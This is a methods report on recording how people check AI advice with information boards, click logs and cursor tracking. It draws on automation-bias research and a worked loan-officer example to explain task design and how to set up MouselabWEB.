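# Recording how people check AI advice: information boards, click logs and mouse tracking

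## Why researchers record the search as well as the answer

In the psychology of decision making, process tracing means recording what a person does while reaching a decision. In this report, that means recording which pieces of information the person opens, in what order and for how long. Psychologists developed these methods from the 1970s onwards to study how people compare options. Researchers now also use them to study whether people check AI advice, meaning a recommendation, alert, score or answer from an automated system that a person may accept or override. The final decision often doesn't show whether the person checked the advice.

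Suppose two loan officers, Dana and Luis, handle the same application. Each reads a one-page summary, finds the application a little shaky and leans towards refusing. An AI system then wrongly recommends approval. The applicant defaulted on another loan last year, and the credit record, one of eight documents in the file, lists the default. Dana approves without opening the credit record. Luis opens it, mistakes the unpaid loan for one that was paid off, and also approves. The credit record is the decisive item in this file, meaning the one that shows whether the advice is wrong. Both officers approved the same bad loan, although only Luis saw the decisive item.

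### What outcome measures capture

Most experiments on AI advice would give Dana and Luis the same score because both show overreliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people judged German listings with AI help, uses an equivalent measure called "detrimental adherence". For each case in which the AI was wrong, it records a yes if the participant followed the AI and a no otherwise, so Dana and Luis would both get a yes.

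In many studies, participants decide alone, see the advice, and then may revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this design. Researchers can compare the two answers to calculate how far the advice moved someone.

The switch rate is how often people change their answer to match the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. If an officer decides 40 applications, initially disagrees with the AI on 10 and switches to its answer on 6 of those, the switch rate is 6/10, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis describe a looser version, the share of all decisions that people change after seeing the advice, which gives the same officer 6/40, or 15%. Switch rates from different papers are therefore directly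 comparable only if they use the same denominator.

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say the bank asks both officers for the applicant's risk of default. Each starts at 30%, the AI says 10%, and each settles on 15%. The weight of advice is (15 − 30)/(10 − 30) = 0.75, so each officer moved three quarters of the way to the AI's figure. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. The measure predates the AI studies. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, inferred from people's first and final judgments how much weight they gave an adviser, and found that they tended to give their own opinion more.

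Dana and Luis each switched, and each has a weight of 0.75. Finer classifications don't distinguish them either. Raees and Papangelis classify the first decision, the advice and the final decision as right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Both officers fall into the same one, because they were right at first, received wrong advice and ended up wrong. Some researchers call this combination "incorrect AI reliance" and others "detrimental over-reliance". With yes-or-no decisions, no further combinations are possible.

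The difference matters if the bank wants to prevent bad loans, not just predict how many it will make. A rule that officers must open the credit record before approving a loan might have prevented Dana's error, but it would not have helped Luis, who needs a clearer document or better training in reading it.

### Automation bias and the search it replaces

Automation bias is using an automated cue in place of one's own search and judgement. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error) or to act on a wrong recommendation or a false alert (a commission error). Dana and Luis both made commission errors. If the AI had been a screening tool that flags suspicious files, and it had not flagged this one, approving the loan would have been an omission error.

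The definition of automation bias includes how people search for information, yet researchers often test for it by counting errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe medicines for nine simulated patients. Each scenario contained one prescription that was dangerous for that patient. Depending on the scenario, the software gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Students always had access to a drug reference and were told to double-check alerts against it. Without alerts, they missed the dangerous prescription in 49.1% of scenarios. When alerts were in use but the software failed to flag it, they missed it in 77.8%. They withheld a safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% of those where a false alert warned against it.

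Those are large effects, and the comparison with the same students working without alerts makes poor knowledge of medicines an unlikely explanation. But the error counts don't show which students skipped the drug reference and which read it and still went wrong. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research that found both patterns. Some studies linked commission errors to looking at less of the information that could verify the advice, as Dana did. Others found what researchers call "looking but not seeing", where people made the errors after looking at everything they needed, as Luis did.

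Verification effort is the work a person puts into testing the advice against other information. Researchers estimate it from the record of what the person opened. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) come close to including a lack of verification in the definition of overreliance. They used three language models to label 1,339 reported AI incidents, and counted as overreliance any case where people relied on a system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". Dana clearly fits that description, but whether Luis does depends on what counts as "adequate".

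Search truncation means that people stop searching earlier with advice than they, or comparable people, do without it. If Dana opens two documents out of eight, the AI may have cut her search short, or she may always open two. To tell which, researchers need a no-advice control, in which people do the same task with the same information but no AI advice. Fairly few studies so far follow the whole route from advice to decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people handle false answers from company chatbots and similar systems, concludes that the literature less often establishes the process between a cue, such as a warning, and the reliance that follows.

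### Three ways of recording the search

Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, define process-tracing data as "time-dependent, predecisional observations", meaning that the observations come before the choice and have an order in time. If Dana reports on a questionnaire after her choice whether she checked the file, her answer does not qualify.

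In political science, "process tracing" has an unrelated meaning. It is a case-study method in which a researcher uses evidence about one or a few cases, such as the outbreak of a particular war, to test whether a proposed cause led to the outcome through the steps a theory predicts. Some foreign policy researchers run computerised decision experiments of the psychological kind and also call them process tracing, so a literature search for the term returns both kinds of study.

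An information board is a table of covered cells that show their content only when a person points at or clicks them. If the bank put its eight documents on a board, the log would have one line for each acquisition (one opening of one cell), with its dwell time (how long the cell stayed open). Dana's log would have no line for the credit record, while Luis's would have one with a dwell time of perhaps four seconds, which is enough to tell them apart. The log would not show that Luis misread the record, because an officer who understood it and deferred to the AI anyway could leave an identical line. The board also changes the task a little, because the researcher has to divide the file into cells, and Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar layout may itself influence what people look up.

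Click and page logs record people working with ordinary documents or web pages instead of a covered table. Software notes their clicks, their queries and the pages they visit. *SearchLog* (2026), for example, is a browser extension that captures search logs in laboratory studies. This is closer to normal work than using an information board, but the record is less detailed. A page may hold thirty facts, and the log doesn't show which of them the person read, if any. It also misses what the person already knows or looks up on a phone. A count of visits can mislead too, unless the log identifies the source. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, some participants "fact-checked" an answer by asking the same chatbot that had given it. Martijn Willemsen, who developed a web-based information board, thinks simple clickstreams contain too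 little information to reveal what a user is thinking. He argues for richer measures, such as hovering and eye tracking, in *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education*, a seminar report edited by Bauer, Carterette and colleagues (2023).

A cursor path is the recorded route of the mouse pointer from a start point to the chosen button. If Luis heads straight for "approve", the path is nearly a straight line; if he is drawn to "refuse" on the way, it may bend towards that button. Researchers read the bend as a sign of conflict between the options. In Joseph Johnson and Gregory Koop's experiment on choices between gambles, people moved directly to the less risky of two possible gains when they chose it, but drifted slightly towards it first when they ended up choosing the riskier one. The path covers only the movement towards an answer, so a bend could suggest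 that Luis had doubts but could not show whether he had opened the credit record. Lindell, House and colleagues (2018) explain in *A tutorial on DynaSearch* that the program Mousetrap records the pointer's position and timing on the way to a target but not how long a click lasts, whereas their own DynaSearch, a tool for studying decisions such as whether to evacuate before a hurricane, records the length of the click but not the route.

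### From cards on a board to chatbots

John Payne introduced the information board to decision research in 1976. The board was a physical grid with options such as cars in the rows and their attributes in the columns. The participant told the experimenter which cell to uncover, and the experimenter noted the choice, showed the content and covered it again. In other versions, people took cards out of envelopes. Payne combined the board with thinking aloud, as did *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, an early study of whether experienced bank loan officers, like the consumers in most earlier research, decide differently when the task grows larger.

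In the 1980s computers replaced the experimenter in recording searches. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, used a new program called Mouselab, which opened a box on the screen whenever the cursor entered it and logged the order and duration of the openings. Sixteen undergraduates each made 40 choices among sets of four gambles, half of them under a 15-second limit. The limit cut the average number of openings per choice from 35.0 to 16.7, and the average time per opening from 0.67 to 0.49 seconds. Payne and colleagues noted that almost all earlier studies of time pressure had related the inputs of a problem to the choices people made, and they agreed with Peter Wright that such analysis is generally not enough to show that people changed strategy. Researchers face the same difficulty when they add AI advice instead of a time limit.

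Later work showed that a theory can predict choices and still be wrong about how people reach them. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing*, describe a test of the priority heuristic, a proposed rule for choosing between gambles. Its steps imply that people should inspect a gamble's worst outcome more often and for longer than its best one. When researchers put the gambles on a board, the record of what people opened largely contradicted the rule. Choices alone could not have settled whether people followed the rule, because one choice can fit several theories.

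Information boards then moved to the web. According to the *Research Applications* page of MouselabWEB, the browser version of Mouselab, researchers have used it in laboratory and online experiments since the summer of 2004. Cursor tracking spread in a similar way after Jonathan Freeman and Nalini Ambady released a free package, MouseTracker, in 2010.

Research on advice mostly developed separately from this work. Studies of human advisers tended to measure the weight of advice. Research on automated aids came largely from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and concentrated on aviation and process control. It produced some of the evidence that people sample too little information. AI assistants have brought the two concerns together, because the assistant and the material for checking it now often appear on the same screen. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking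 from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos and could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers logged the sequence of actions behind each answer. In 41.9% of the AI-assisted cases, people asked the assistant without watching the segment that contained the answer, while in 25.5% they watched the segment and never asked. With short videos, the share who asked and then checked the reply against the video was 7.9% when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it gave deceptive answers. Some people evidently noticed a problem, but even with deceptive answers most did not go back to the video.

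## Designing a task in which checking leaves a trace

A log can show whether someone checked AI advice only if the task gives people something to open and a reason to open it. Before building the task, researchers decide where to put the information that exposes wrong advice, how often the advice is wrong, when people see the advice and whom to compare them with. They also need to take care with pay, delays and screen layout, because each can raise or lower checking regardless of the advice.

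### Putting the error behind one cell

Suppose the bank that employs Dana and Luis tests its officers with an information board. The board has a row for each of three loan applicants and a column for each of four attributes, and the officer must choose one applicant. The bank's rules are to prefer the strongest finances but never to lend to someone whose job ends before the loan does. Above the board, the AI recommends applicant B. The cells contain the following:

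| Applicant | Monthly income | Debt | Payment history | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,800 | $6,000 | One late payment | Permanent job |
| B | $4,600 | $3,000 | No late payments | Contract ends next month |
| C | $3,100 | $9,000 | Three late payments | Permanent job |

B is the best applicant on income, debt and payment history, so the advice looks sound until the officer opens B's employment record. That cell is the decisive item, and it makes A the right choice.

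An officer can accept the recommendation without opening anything. Another could open the eleven cells that don't show when B's contract ends and still have no reason to doubt it. If the end date appeared next to the recommendation, every officer would see it and the log could not show who had checked it. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) split the information in the same way on a hiring dashboard, where the planted errors showed only below the first screen.

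In many tasks, a person has to check more than one piece of information to find an error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked it, and disappeared again after ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings, medium ones three or four, and the hardest two readings plus two test interventions. The researchers also listed readings that were useful but not necessary. Over three blocks, the students opened fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Someone who counted only clicks could have mistaken this for growing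 carelessness.

The decisive item also has to be clear. If B's record read "contract under review", an officer could study it carefully and still reasonably choose B. The simplest test is to show the uncovered cell to a few people beforehand and see whether they reject the advice. Explicit rules also help. Lyell and colleagues, for example, told their medical students to follow the drug reference wherever it contradicted an alert. Finally, the decisive item should move between attributes from board to board, or officers will learn to open only the employment column.

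### How often the advice is wrong, and where the errors fall

Only wrong advice can reveal overreliance. The AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* was right on 75% of trials, so a quarter of the trials could be used to study overreliance. A task still needs trials with right advice, because without them a person who rejects everything would look like a careful checker. The experiment's participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected right advice. They overrode 39% of the wrong recommendations and 28% of the right ones, so their overrides were only slightly better than indiscriminate.

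Making the AI wrong more often gives more usable trials per person, but it also changes how people behave. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) simulated a chemical plant in which alarms were correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew the rate and could check an alarm against the raw data, which took about eight seconds away from another task. Checking was the most common response in every group up to 70%. It dropped clearly only at 90%, where people mostly acted on the alarm without checking. A study whose AI is right 70% of the time may therefore find much more checking than it would with a more accurate system.

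People also learn from experience whether checking pays. Roth, Wänke and Erev, in *Click Or Skip*, gave 48 participants 100 choices between checking a product and accepting it unchecked. Checking cost 1 point and prevented a large loss that came up in one trial out of ten. The average results were:

skip: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−11) = 0.7 points

check: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 points

Checking was the better policy, but in nine trials out of ten it left people a point worse off. Participants didn't know the odds, and after each trial they saw how many points both options would have earned. The share who checked fell from 71% on the first trial to 23% on the third, and averaged 41% over all 100 trials. If the bank showed officers the right answer after every board, and the AI were usually right, officers would probably check less too.

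Rare errors are also easier to overlook. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), image labellers missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer, and in one condition with 10% targets, individuals missed more than half. An officer who has seen fifteen harmless employment records in a row may open the sixteenth without noticing the end date.

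A first error changes how people treat the advice that follows it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used an earlier version of the spacecraft task. The aid reported nine faults correctly but failed to report the tenth. Among participants who had only been told that the aid could fail, 80% missed that fault. When the aid failed to report another fault three faults later, 22.2% missed it. The groups were small, with 23 people in total, but Manzey and colleagues found a similar effect in their second spacecraft experiment, with 88 students. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 20.4% followed it if the aid had worked perfectly until then, compared with 4.5% if it had failed once at the start.

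So each person gives only one clean observation of how they respond to an unexpected error. In a session of 20 boards with four wrong recommendations, the bank might show at least five right recommendations before the first wrong one, vary the positions of the other three between officers, and analyse the first error separately. It should avoid putting an error where people expect a trick, such as on the last board. Manzey and colleagues kept the students in that second experiment from knowing when the end was near by telling them all to expect five blocks, although the sessions contained one or four.

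### When the advice appears

If the AI recommends B while all twelve cells are still covered, the advice can affect the whole search. Most real systems also give advice this early. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses advice that arrives before people pay to gather their own information. The advice changes what they gather, and in some decision problems the final choice is worse than it would have been without the advice. In an experiment reported in *First Impressions* (2026), 278 people judged products using AI summaries and user reviews. The summaries had more influence when people read them first, while the reviews had similar influence in either position.

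In the design that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the Judge-Advisor System, participants give a first judgement before they see the advice and a final one afterwards. Researchers need both answers to calculate switch rates and the weight of advice. The drawback for process tracing is that officers finish their main search before the advice arrives, so the advice can't cut it short. Only the cells an officer opens after seeing the recommendation can count as checking it. Having to commit to an answer first may also make officers search harder than they would at work. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from the answers when the first judgement and the advice agree. That would happen often on the loan board, because an officer who skips the employment column will choose B without any help.

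Offering advice on request shows who wants it, but the people who ask differ from those who don't. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), participants could click a button to see a model's answer to a test question, and several said they hadn't clicked when they felt sure of their own answer. The stakes also change who asks. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants requested AI advice substantially less often when money depended on the answer, and the researchers ran a further experiment in which people could not avoid the advice. If the bank compared officers who asked the AI with officers who didn't, it would partly be comparing unsure officers with confident ones. The bank would be safer choosing at random which officers have the button, then comparing those who have it with those who don't.

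Researchers who make participants request information should log the attempt as well as the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants had to enter a code before a time limit to see one of the recommendations, so a log of attempts separates people who never tried from people who tried and failed.

### The no-advice control

In the first spacecraft experiment, between 36% and 50% of the students who worked with an aid followed its one wrong diagnosis, depending on the type of aid. The difficulty of the fault can't explain these errors, because 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid identified it correctly.

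In the loan example, a control group that gets no AI advice but works under the same rules and pay shows the bank how many officers open B's employment record and how many choose B without being advised to. Without this group, the bank could still compare two versions of the advice, such as with and without a warning, and check whether officers who opened the decisive item rejected B more often. But it could not conclude that the AI made officers search less, that the AI caused the bad loans, or that officers do better with the AI than without it.

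A control without AI removes everything on the AI's panel. If the panel also lists reasons, such as B's high income, the bank won't know whether the recommendation or the reasons changed the search. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) addressed this with five conditions. One had no AI, three had a recommendation, alone or with additions, and one let participants explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. More conditions require more participants, and that study recruited 320 and kept 290.

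The same officers can also work both with and without advice, which takes fewer people and allows each officer to be compared with themselves. But an officer who starts without advice may get used to opening every cell and keep doing so out of habit once the AI is introduced. Half the officers should therefore start with the AI and half without it.

### What a check costs and what it earns

Opening a cell can require a click, a wait or a fee. A click takes little effort, and a prominent button may prompt people to check by reminding them that they can. *The Decision to Verify* placed a "Web Search" button on each question page that opened search results for that question in a new tab, so participants did not have to write a query. The researchers intended this to encourage fact-checking, so the checking rates they found may be higher than in ordinary chatbot use.

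Longer waits seem to put people off checking less than one might expect. In another of their alarm experiments, Manzey and colleagues lengthened each check from about 8 seconds to about 14 and found almost the same pattern of checking. Adding a simultaneous task did affect how people responded. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. If the bank wants its test to resemble a busy branch, a second task such as answering customers' messages is probably more useful than a slow board.

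Charging a fee for each opening lets researchers calculate how much searching is worthwhile. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), for example, deducted 1 point from the score for each click in a planning task. But officers don't pay to open a file at work, and in the task some may stop early to save points rather than because they trust the AI. The control group has to pay the same fee.

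Paying for accuracy can be a weak incentive to check. Say the bank pays 10 cents for each right choice and the AI is right on 80% of boards. An officer who always accepts the advice earns 8 cents a board on average, and one who checks and always chooses correctly earns 10. If a check takes 15 seconds, the 2 extra cents amount to $4.80 an hour. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in such studies, notes that rewarding overall accuracy may leave overreliance in place. Among other alternatives, it suggests rewarding accuracy when the AI is wrong. That makes checking worthwhile, but officers who know the rule will expect errors. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gave a bonus for correct answers that participants worked out independently, even if they matched the AI's, so people could not earn it just by contradicting the advice.

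Flat pay per board rewards speed and so discourages checking, especially if the recording tool is slow. In a pilot for *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), where people read text through a small window that they moved with the mouse, 20 of 68 respondents commented on the mouse tracking, and 7 of those complained that it slowed them down. The researchers recommend adjusting pay for the extra time. Roth and colleagues found that raising the chance that a check turns out to be worthwhile can increase checking far more than making checks cheaper.

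### Layout, and whether people saw the advice

Officers who read from left to right will reach the employment column last, and some will stop before it. If officers rarely open that column, the reason could be its position rather than anything about the AI. Rotating the four columns and three rows gives 4 × 3 = 12 layouts in which each cell takes every position once. The bank can spread these evenly across officers, and each officer should keep one layout throughout so that they don't have to hunt for the headings. Button positions need to vary too. Roth and colleagues swapped "Check" and "Continue" between the top and bottom of the screen.

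An officer who never noticed the recommendation can't have relied on it. *More Isn't Always Better* required participants to select the features the AI had highlighted before making their final decision. This makes people read the advice, but on the loan board it would also steer officers to income, debt and payment history, the three columns that support B. Manzey and colleagues instead stopped the spacecraft simulation right after the student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed. Asking then can't change the search the log has just recorded. The question works only once per person, because officers who expect it will pay attention to the advice for that reason.

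### Faults that show up in the data

The most common fault is probably a task in which everyone opens everything. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), participants could click to reveal the evidence for and against an option. Of 91 people, 57 did so in every round, and most opened both pieces within a few seconds of each other. With only two items and no penalty for opening them, people had little reason to leave one closed. On the loan board, the same fault would put search depth (the share of items that a person opens at least once) close to 100% both with and without advice. The bank couldn't conclude that the AI has no effect on searching, because search depth can't vary much when people have little reason to leave anything closed. The board needs more cells, a penalty for opening them or a competing task.

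The opposite fault is that nobody opens any cells, and the control group helps identify it. If officers without advice also leave the cells closed, they are guessing, and their choices will split about evenly among the three applicants. Opening a cell is then too expensive or the pay is too low. If the control group searches normally and only the officers with advice open nothing, the task is fine and the bank has found a large effect of the advice.

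Other patterns indicate problems with the decisive item. If officers in the control group open B's employment record and still choose B, the record is unclear or they have not understood the rule. If officers with advice reject B equally often whether or not they opened the record, they can detect the error without it, perhaps because the recommendation looks odd or because errors appear at regular intervals, such as on every fifth board. If officers end up opening only one column as the session goes on but remain accurate, they have learned where the errors are.

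If openings jump straight after the first wrong recommendation, the later trials measure suspicion as well as ordinary checking. The bank will see this only by looking at the trials in order, because an average over the whole session hides the jump. If officers choose B equally often with and without the AI, they may have ignored the advice or never seen it, and only their answers to the question about the advice can show which.

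## Building an information board

The bank's task has three loan applicants, four attributes, a rule for choosing and a wrong recommendation for applicant B. To record how officers check that recommendation, the bank covers the twelve cells and has the computer log each time an officer uncovers one. Most boards of this kind follow Mouselab, a 1980s program that opened a box on the screen whenever the cursor entered it.

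### What happens when an officer opens a cell

The row and column headings and the recommendation stay visible, and covers hide everything else. MouselabWEB's *Technical notes* describe how a box works in the browser version. Each box has three layers: a white inside that carries the text, a dark grey outside that hides it, and a transparent image on top. When the pointer moves onto the image, a script hides the grey layer to reveal the text. When the pointer moves off, the script hides the text again. The program stores the time of both events.

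Suppose Luis works through one board, and the log contains these lines, with times in milliseconds since the board appeared:

| Time | Event | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Board appears | |
| 1,240 | Open | B, income |
| 1,930 | Close | B, income |
| 1,960 | Open | B, debt |
| 2,020 | Close | B, debt |
| 2,050 | Open | B, payment history |
| 2,110 | Close | B, payment history |
| 2,140 | Open | B, employment |
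| 4,390 | Close | B, employment |
| 5,600 | Choice | B |

Dwell time is the closing time minus the opening time. It was 690 milliseconds for B's income and 2,250 milliseconds for B's employment. Luis kept the decisive item open long enough to read it and still chose B.

The two openings of 60 milliseconds are probably accidents. The cursor had to cross B's debt and payment history to get from the first column to the fourth, and the program opened both cells as it passed. A researcher who counts every opening would credit Luis with four acquisitions when he probably read only two cells.

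*Dynamic MouselabWEB* (Yıldırım and Erpolat Taşabat, 2019) puts the timing precision of most computers at a sixtieth of a second, or about 17 milliseconds. This is ample for timing a box that is open for two seconds, but coarse for one that is open for 60 milliseconds. The paper also describes two assumptions that researchers make when they treat a log of box openings as evidence of thinking, drawn from work by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta.

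The occurrence assumption is that people can't use information without opening its box. It holds on the loan board because nobody knows beforehand when B's contract ends. It would fail if the AI mentioned the contract in its explanation, or if an officer recognised the applicant.

Adjacency is the assumption that people open a box when they need its content instead of memorising it earlier, because short-term memory is limited and reopening a box takes little effort. This assumption is shakier. Luis closed the employment record 1.2 seconds before he chose, and he may have spent that time thinking about it with no box open. If reopening a box were slow, officers would have more reason to memorise its content, and the log would contain fewer second looks.

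### Hovering or clicking, and how many cells stay open

Hovering is quick, so it disturbs people less, but it records cells that the cursor merely crossed and doesn't work on a touch screen, which has no pointer. Clicking is deliberate, so Luis would have clicked twice and the log would have two openings. But clicking takes more effort on every cell, which matters when a typical opening in Payne and colleagues' experiment lasted only about half a second. In a study of AI advice, the most important line in the log is the one for the decisive item, and requiring a click ensures that the person opened it on purpose. Hovering can be nearly as reliable if the cell waits a fraction of a second before it opens.

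In the original Mouselab, only one cell could be open at a time. An officer who wants to compare A's income with B's must open one, remember the figure and open the other. The log records the comparison as two consecutive openings and any return to a cell as a new line. If cells stay open after the first click, officers can compare them by eye, which is easier and closer to reading a normal table. But the log no longer shows how long they looked at each cell or whether they went back to it.

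A bank that only wants to know whether officers opened B's employment record could let cells stay open, but it has to close them if it wants dwell times. The spacecraft task of Manzey and colleagues is an intermediate case because each reading disappeared automatically ten seconds after the click. Its log has exact opening times but doesn't show how long the student read, since the program set the ten seconds.

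MouselabWEB's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn that reading order has strong effects, because people tend to start with the upper left box and so give it more attention whatever it contains. The MouselabWEB demonstration has eight box orders and accepts any positive whole number as a condition number, so a researcher can number the participants and have the program cycle through the orders. Each box sits in its own table cell, and a researcher who knows some HTML can place the cells anywhere on the page instead of in a grid, for instance to imitate a real loan file.

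### Setting up the board

Martijn Willemsen and Eric Johnson, the Johnson of Payne, Bettman and Johnson, created MouselabWEB. It is free and open-source, and financial analysts, submarine commanders and ordinary consumers have all made decisions on it in studies. Participants need only a browser and a mouse. The researcher has more to do:

1. Write the content of the twelve cells and give each one a permanent name, such as "B-employment". The log must store this name and not just the position on the screen. Otherwise, once the layouts differ between officers, nobody will be able to tell which cell was the decisive one.
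2. Build the grid in the MouselabWEB Designer, an online editor that produces the finished page as HTML or PHP code. This is where the researcher chooses how boxes open and close and which orders to use.
3. Link the pages. Yıldırım and Erpolat Taşabat describe the usual sequence of an introduction, practice boards, the decision itself and a questionnaire, with the address of the next page written into each one.
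4. Put the pages on a web server that runs PHP, with a MySQL database to hold the records. Researchers without one can have the program email them the data.
5. Work through every layout and compare the log with what happened on the screen. The Designer can test each order separately, and a companion program, the Datalyser, replays a participant's session box by box.

Willemsen and Johnson say this is easier than it sounds, and suggest that anyone who gets stuck ask a friend who knows the subject. The program is old, and the browsers they tested it on include Internet Explorer 6 and Netscape 7. Willemsen told a seminar documented by Bauer and colleagues that he has put a newer version, mouselabWEB20, on GitHub.

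Dynamic MouselabWEB extends the idea by letting participants first choose which options and attributes they want on their board, much as online shoppers filter a list. Yıldırım and Erpolat Taşabat had 32 final-year statistics students choose a job this way, while 20 used an ordinary board. The first group looked at more information and took longer. The groups were small, and the result may not carry over to checking advice. An officer who builds a personal board could leave out the employment column, which holds the decisive item, before the log begins. That is a kind of failure to check, but officers who work with different information are hard to compare.

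Researchers who run experiments in survey software can use QButterfly (Ebert, Scheppler and colleagues, 2023), a free toolkit written for those with little technical background. It displays web pages within Qualtrics and LimeSurvey and records what people click, so it suits a bank that wants to test a realistic loan page with links to open. Lindell and colleagues built DynaSearch for tasks in which the information changes while people decide. It presents a series of situation reports and logs which words, numbers and graphics people look up in each.

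Whatever the software, the researcher has to decide whether to cover the advice. Leaving it uncovered imitates most workplace systems, where the recommendation is already visible but the evidence takes effort to reach. Giving it its own cover records when the officer opened it, so the researcher can separate what the officer checked before seeing the advice from what they checked afterwards. But some officers will never open it, and their boards should be grouped with those from designs that give advice only on request.

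### Do covers change what people do?

The main objection to information boards is that they may alter the behaviour they record. Comparing two incomes on a board takes two hand movements and some memory, while on an ordinary screen it takes only a glance. As a result, people may look up less information, or search in a tidier order, than they normally would.

In 1996 Gerald Lohse and Eric Johnson, one of Mouselab's developers, compared Mouselab with an eye tracker, a device that records where a person looks, as people chose between apartments and between gambles. The two methods gave significantly different results on ten measures, including which options people chose. With Mouselab, people took longer to collect information and searched more systematically. In a chapter of *Foundations for Tracing Intuition*, edited by Glöckner and Witteman (2010), Elisabeth Norman and Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck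 discuss both tools as ways of studying intuition.

In *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, Glöckner and Betsch (2008) used the objection to challenge the well-known finding that people in Mouselab studies tend to stop weighing all the information under time pressure and rely on shortcuts, such as deciding on the most important attribute alone. They suspected that the tool was responsible, because a person with only a few seconds can't open every box, however fast they think. One of their experiments showed all the information openly, and another used standard Mouselab with different time limits. When nothing restricted the search, people could weigh and add up all the information extremely quickly. A third experiment, with more complex decisions, gave the same result. Payne and colleagues' finding that a 15-second limit halved the number of boxes people opened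 may therefore partly reflect how fast people can move a mouse.

Covers are not the only thing that can have this effect. Söllner, Bröder and Hilbig (2013), in *Deliberation versus automaticity in decision making*, never covered anything. They asked 83 students which of two invented cities was larger, and gave them four features of each city, ranked by how well they predicted size. From the choices, decision times and confidence ratings, they inferred how each student had combined the features. The same students saw the information in three formats:

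| Format | Combined everything at once | Weighed features step by step | Decided on the best feature that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly grid of plus and minus signs | 47 | 22 | 12 |
| Letters scattered as on a map | 18 | 42 | 22 |
| The same map with irrelevant letters added | 17 | 33 | 31 |

The harder the students had to search for the information, the more of them based their decision on a single feature. In a further experiment, with 40 people in each group, 30 combined all the information at once when the grid kept the same order. Only 15 did so when the rows changed order on every trial, and 14 when the cells within each city were also in random order. A small amount of searching was enough to change how people decided, and more searching made little further difference.

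These classifications depend on decision times. Those times become noisier when people have to search, and the noise could make fast combiners look like step-by-step ones. Söllner and colleagues rejected noise as a full explanation because it would not also increase the number of people who decide on one feature. Their results are another reason to keep each officer on one layout throughout the session.

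Even with an open display, people may not weigh everything they see. In *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, Pachur (2022) reviewed studies in which all the information was in plain view, and the share of people who relied on only part of it ranged from 0% to 81%. In one study, customs officers judged which passengers to search from on-screen profiles. A rule that stops at the first telling attribute described almost two thirds of the officers better than a rule that weighs every attribute. In two experiments of his own, Pachur found that people used the first-attribute rule more often with eight attributes than with four, and that those who tried to use all eight were slow and made many mistakes. He links this to the limits of vision, since people can take in about four objects at a glance and have to count beyond that. So if Dana bases her decision on one column of a covered board,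 she might do the same with an open file of eight documents.

Covers also stop an officer from seeing the contents of the cells around the open one. People tend to favour the option they happen to attend to more, and *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* (Eum, Dolbier and Rangel, 2023) found that this tendency is about half as strong when they can also see the other option in their peripheral vision. The cells an officer opens on a covered board may therefore sway the choice more than the same figures would on an ordinary page.

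People who use the method defend it partly on practical grounds. Willemsen describes MouselabWEB as something like a cheap, simple eye tracker that works in online studies, where a laboratory device can't be used. To make the covers less severe, some newer browser tools blur the whole display and let the participant move a small sharp window over it with the mouse, so that people can still see where things are. When 50 people used one such tool and an eye tracker, the dwell times from the two correlated highly.

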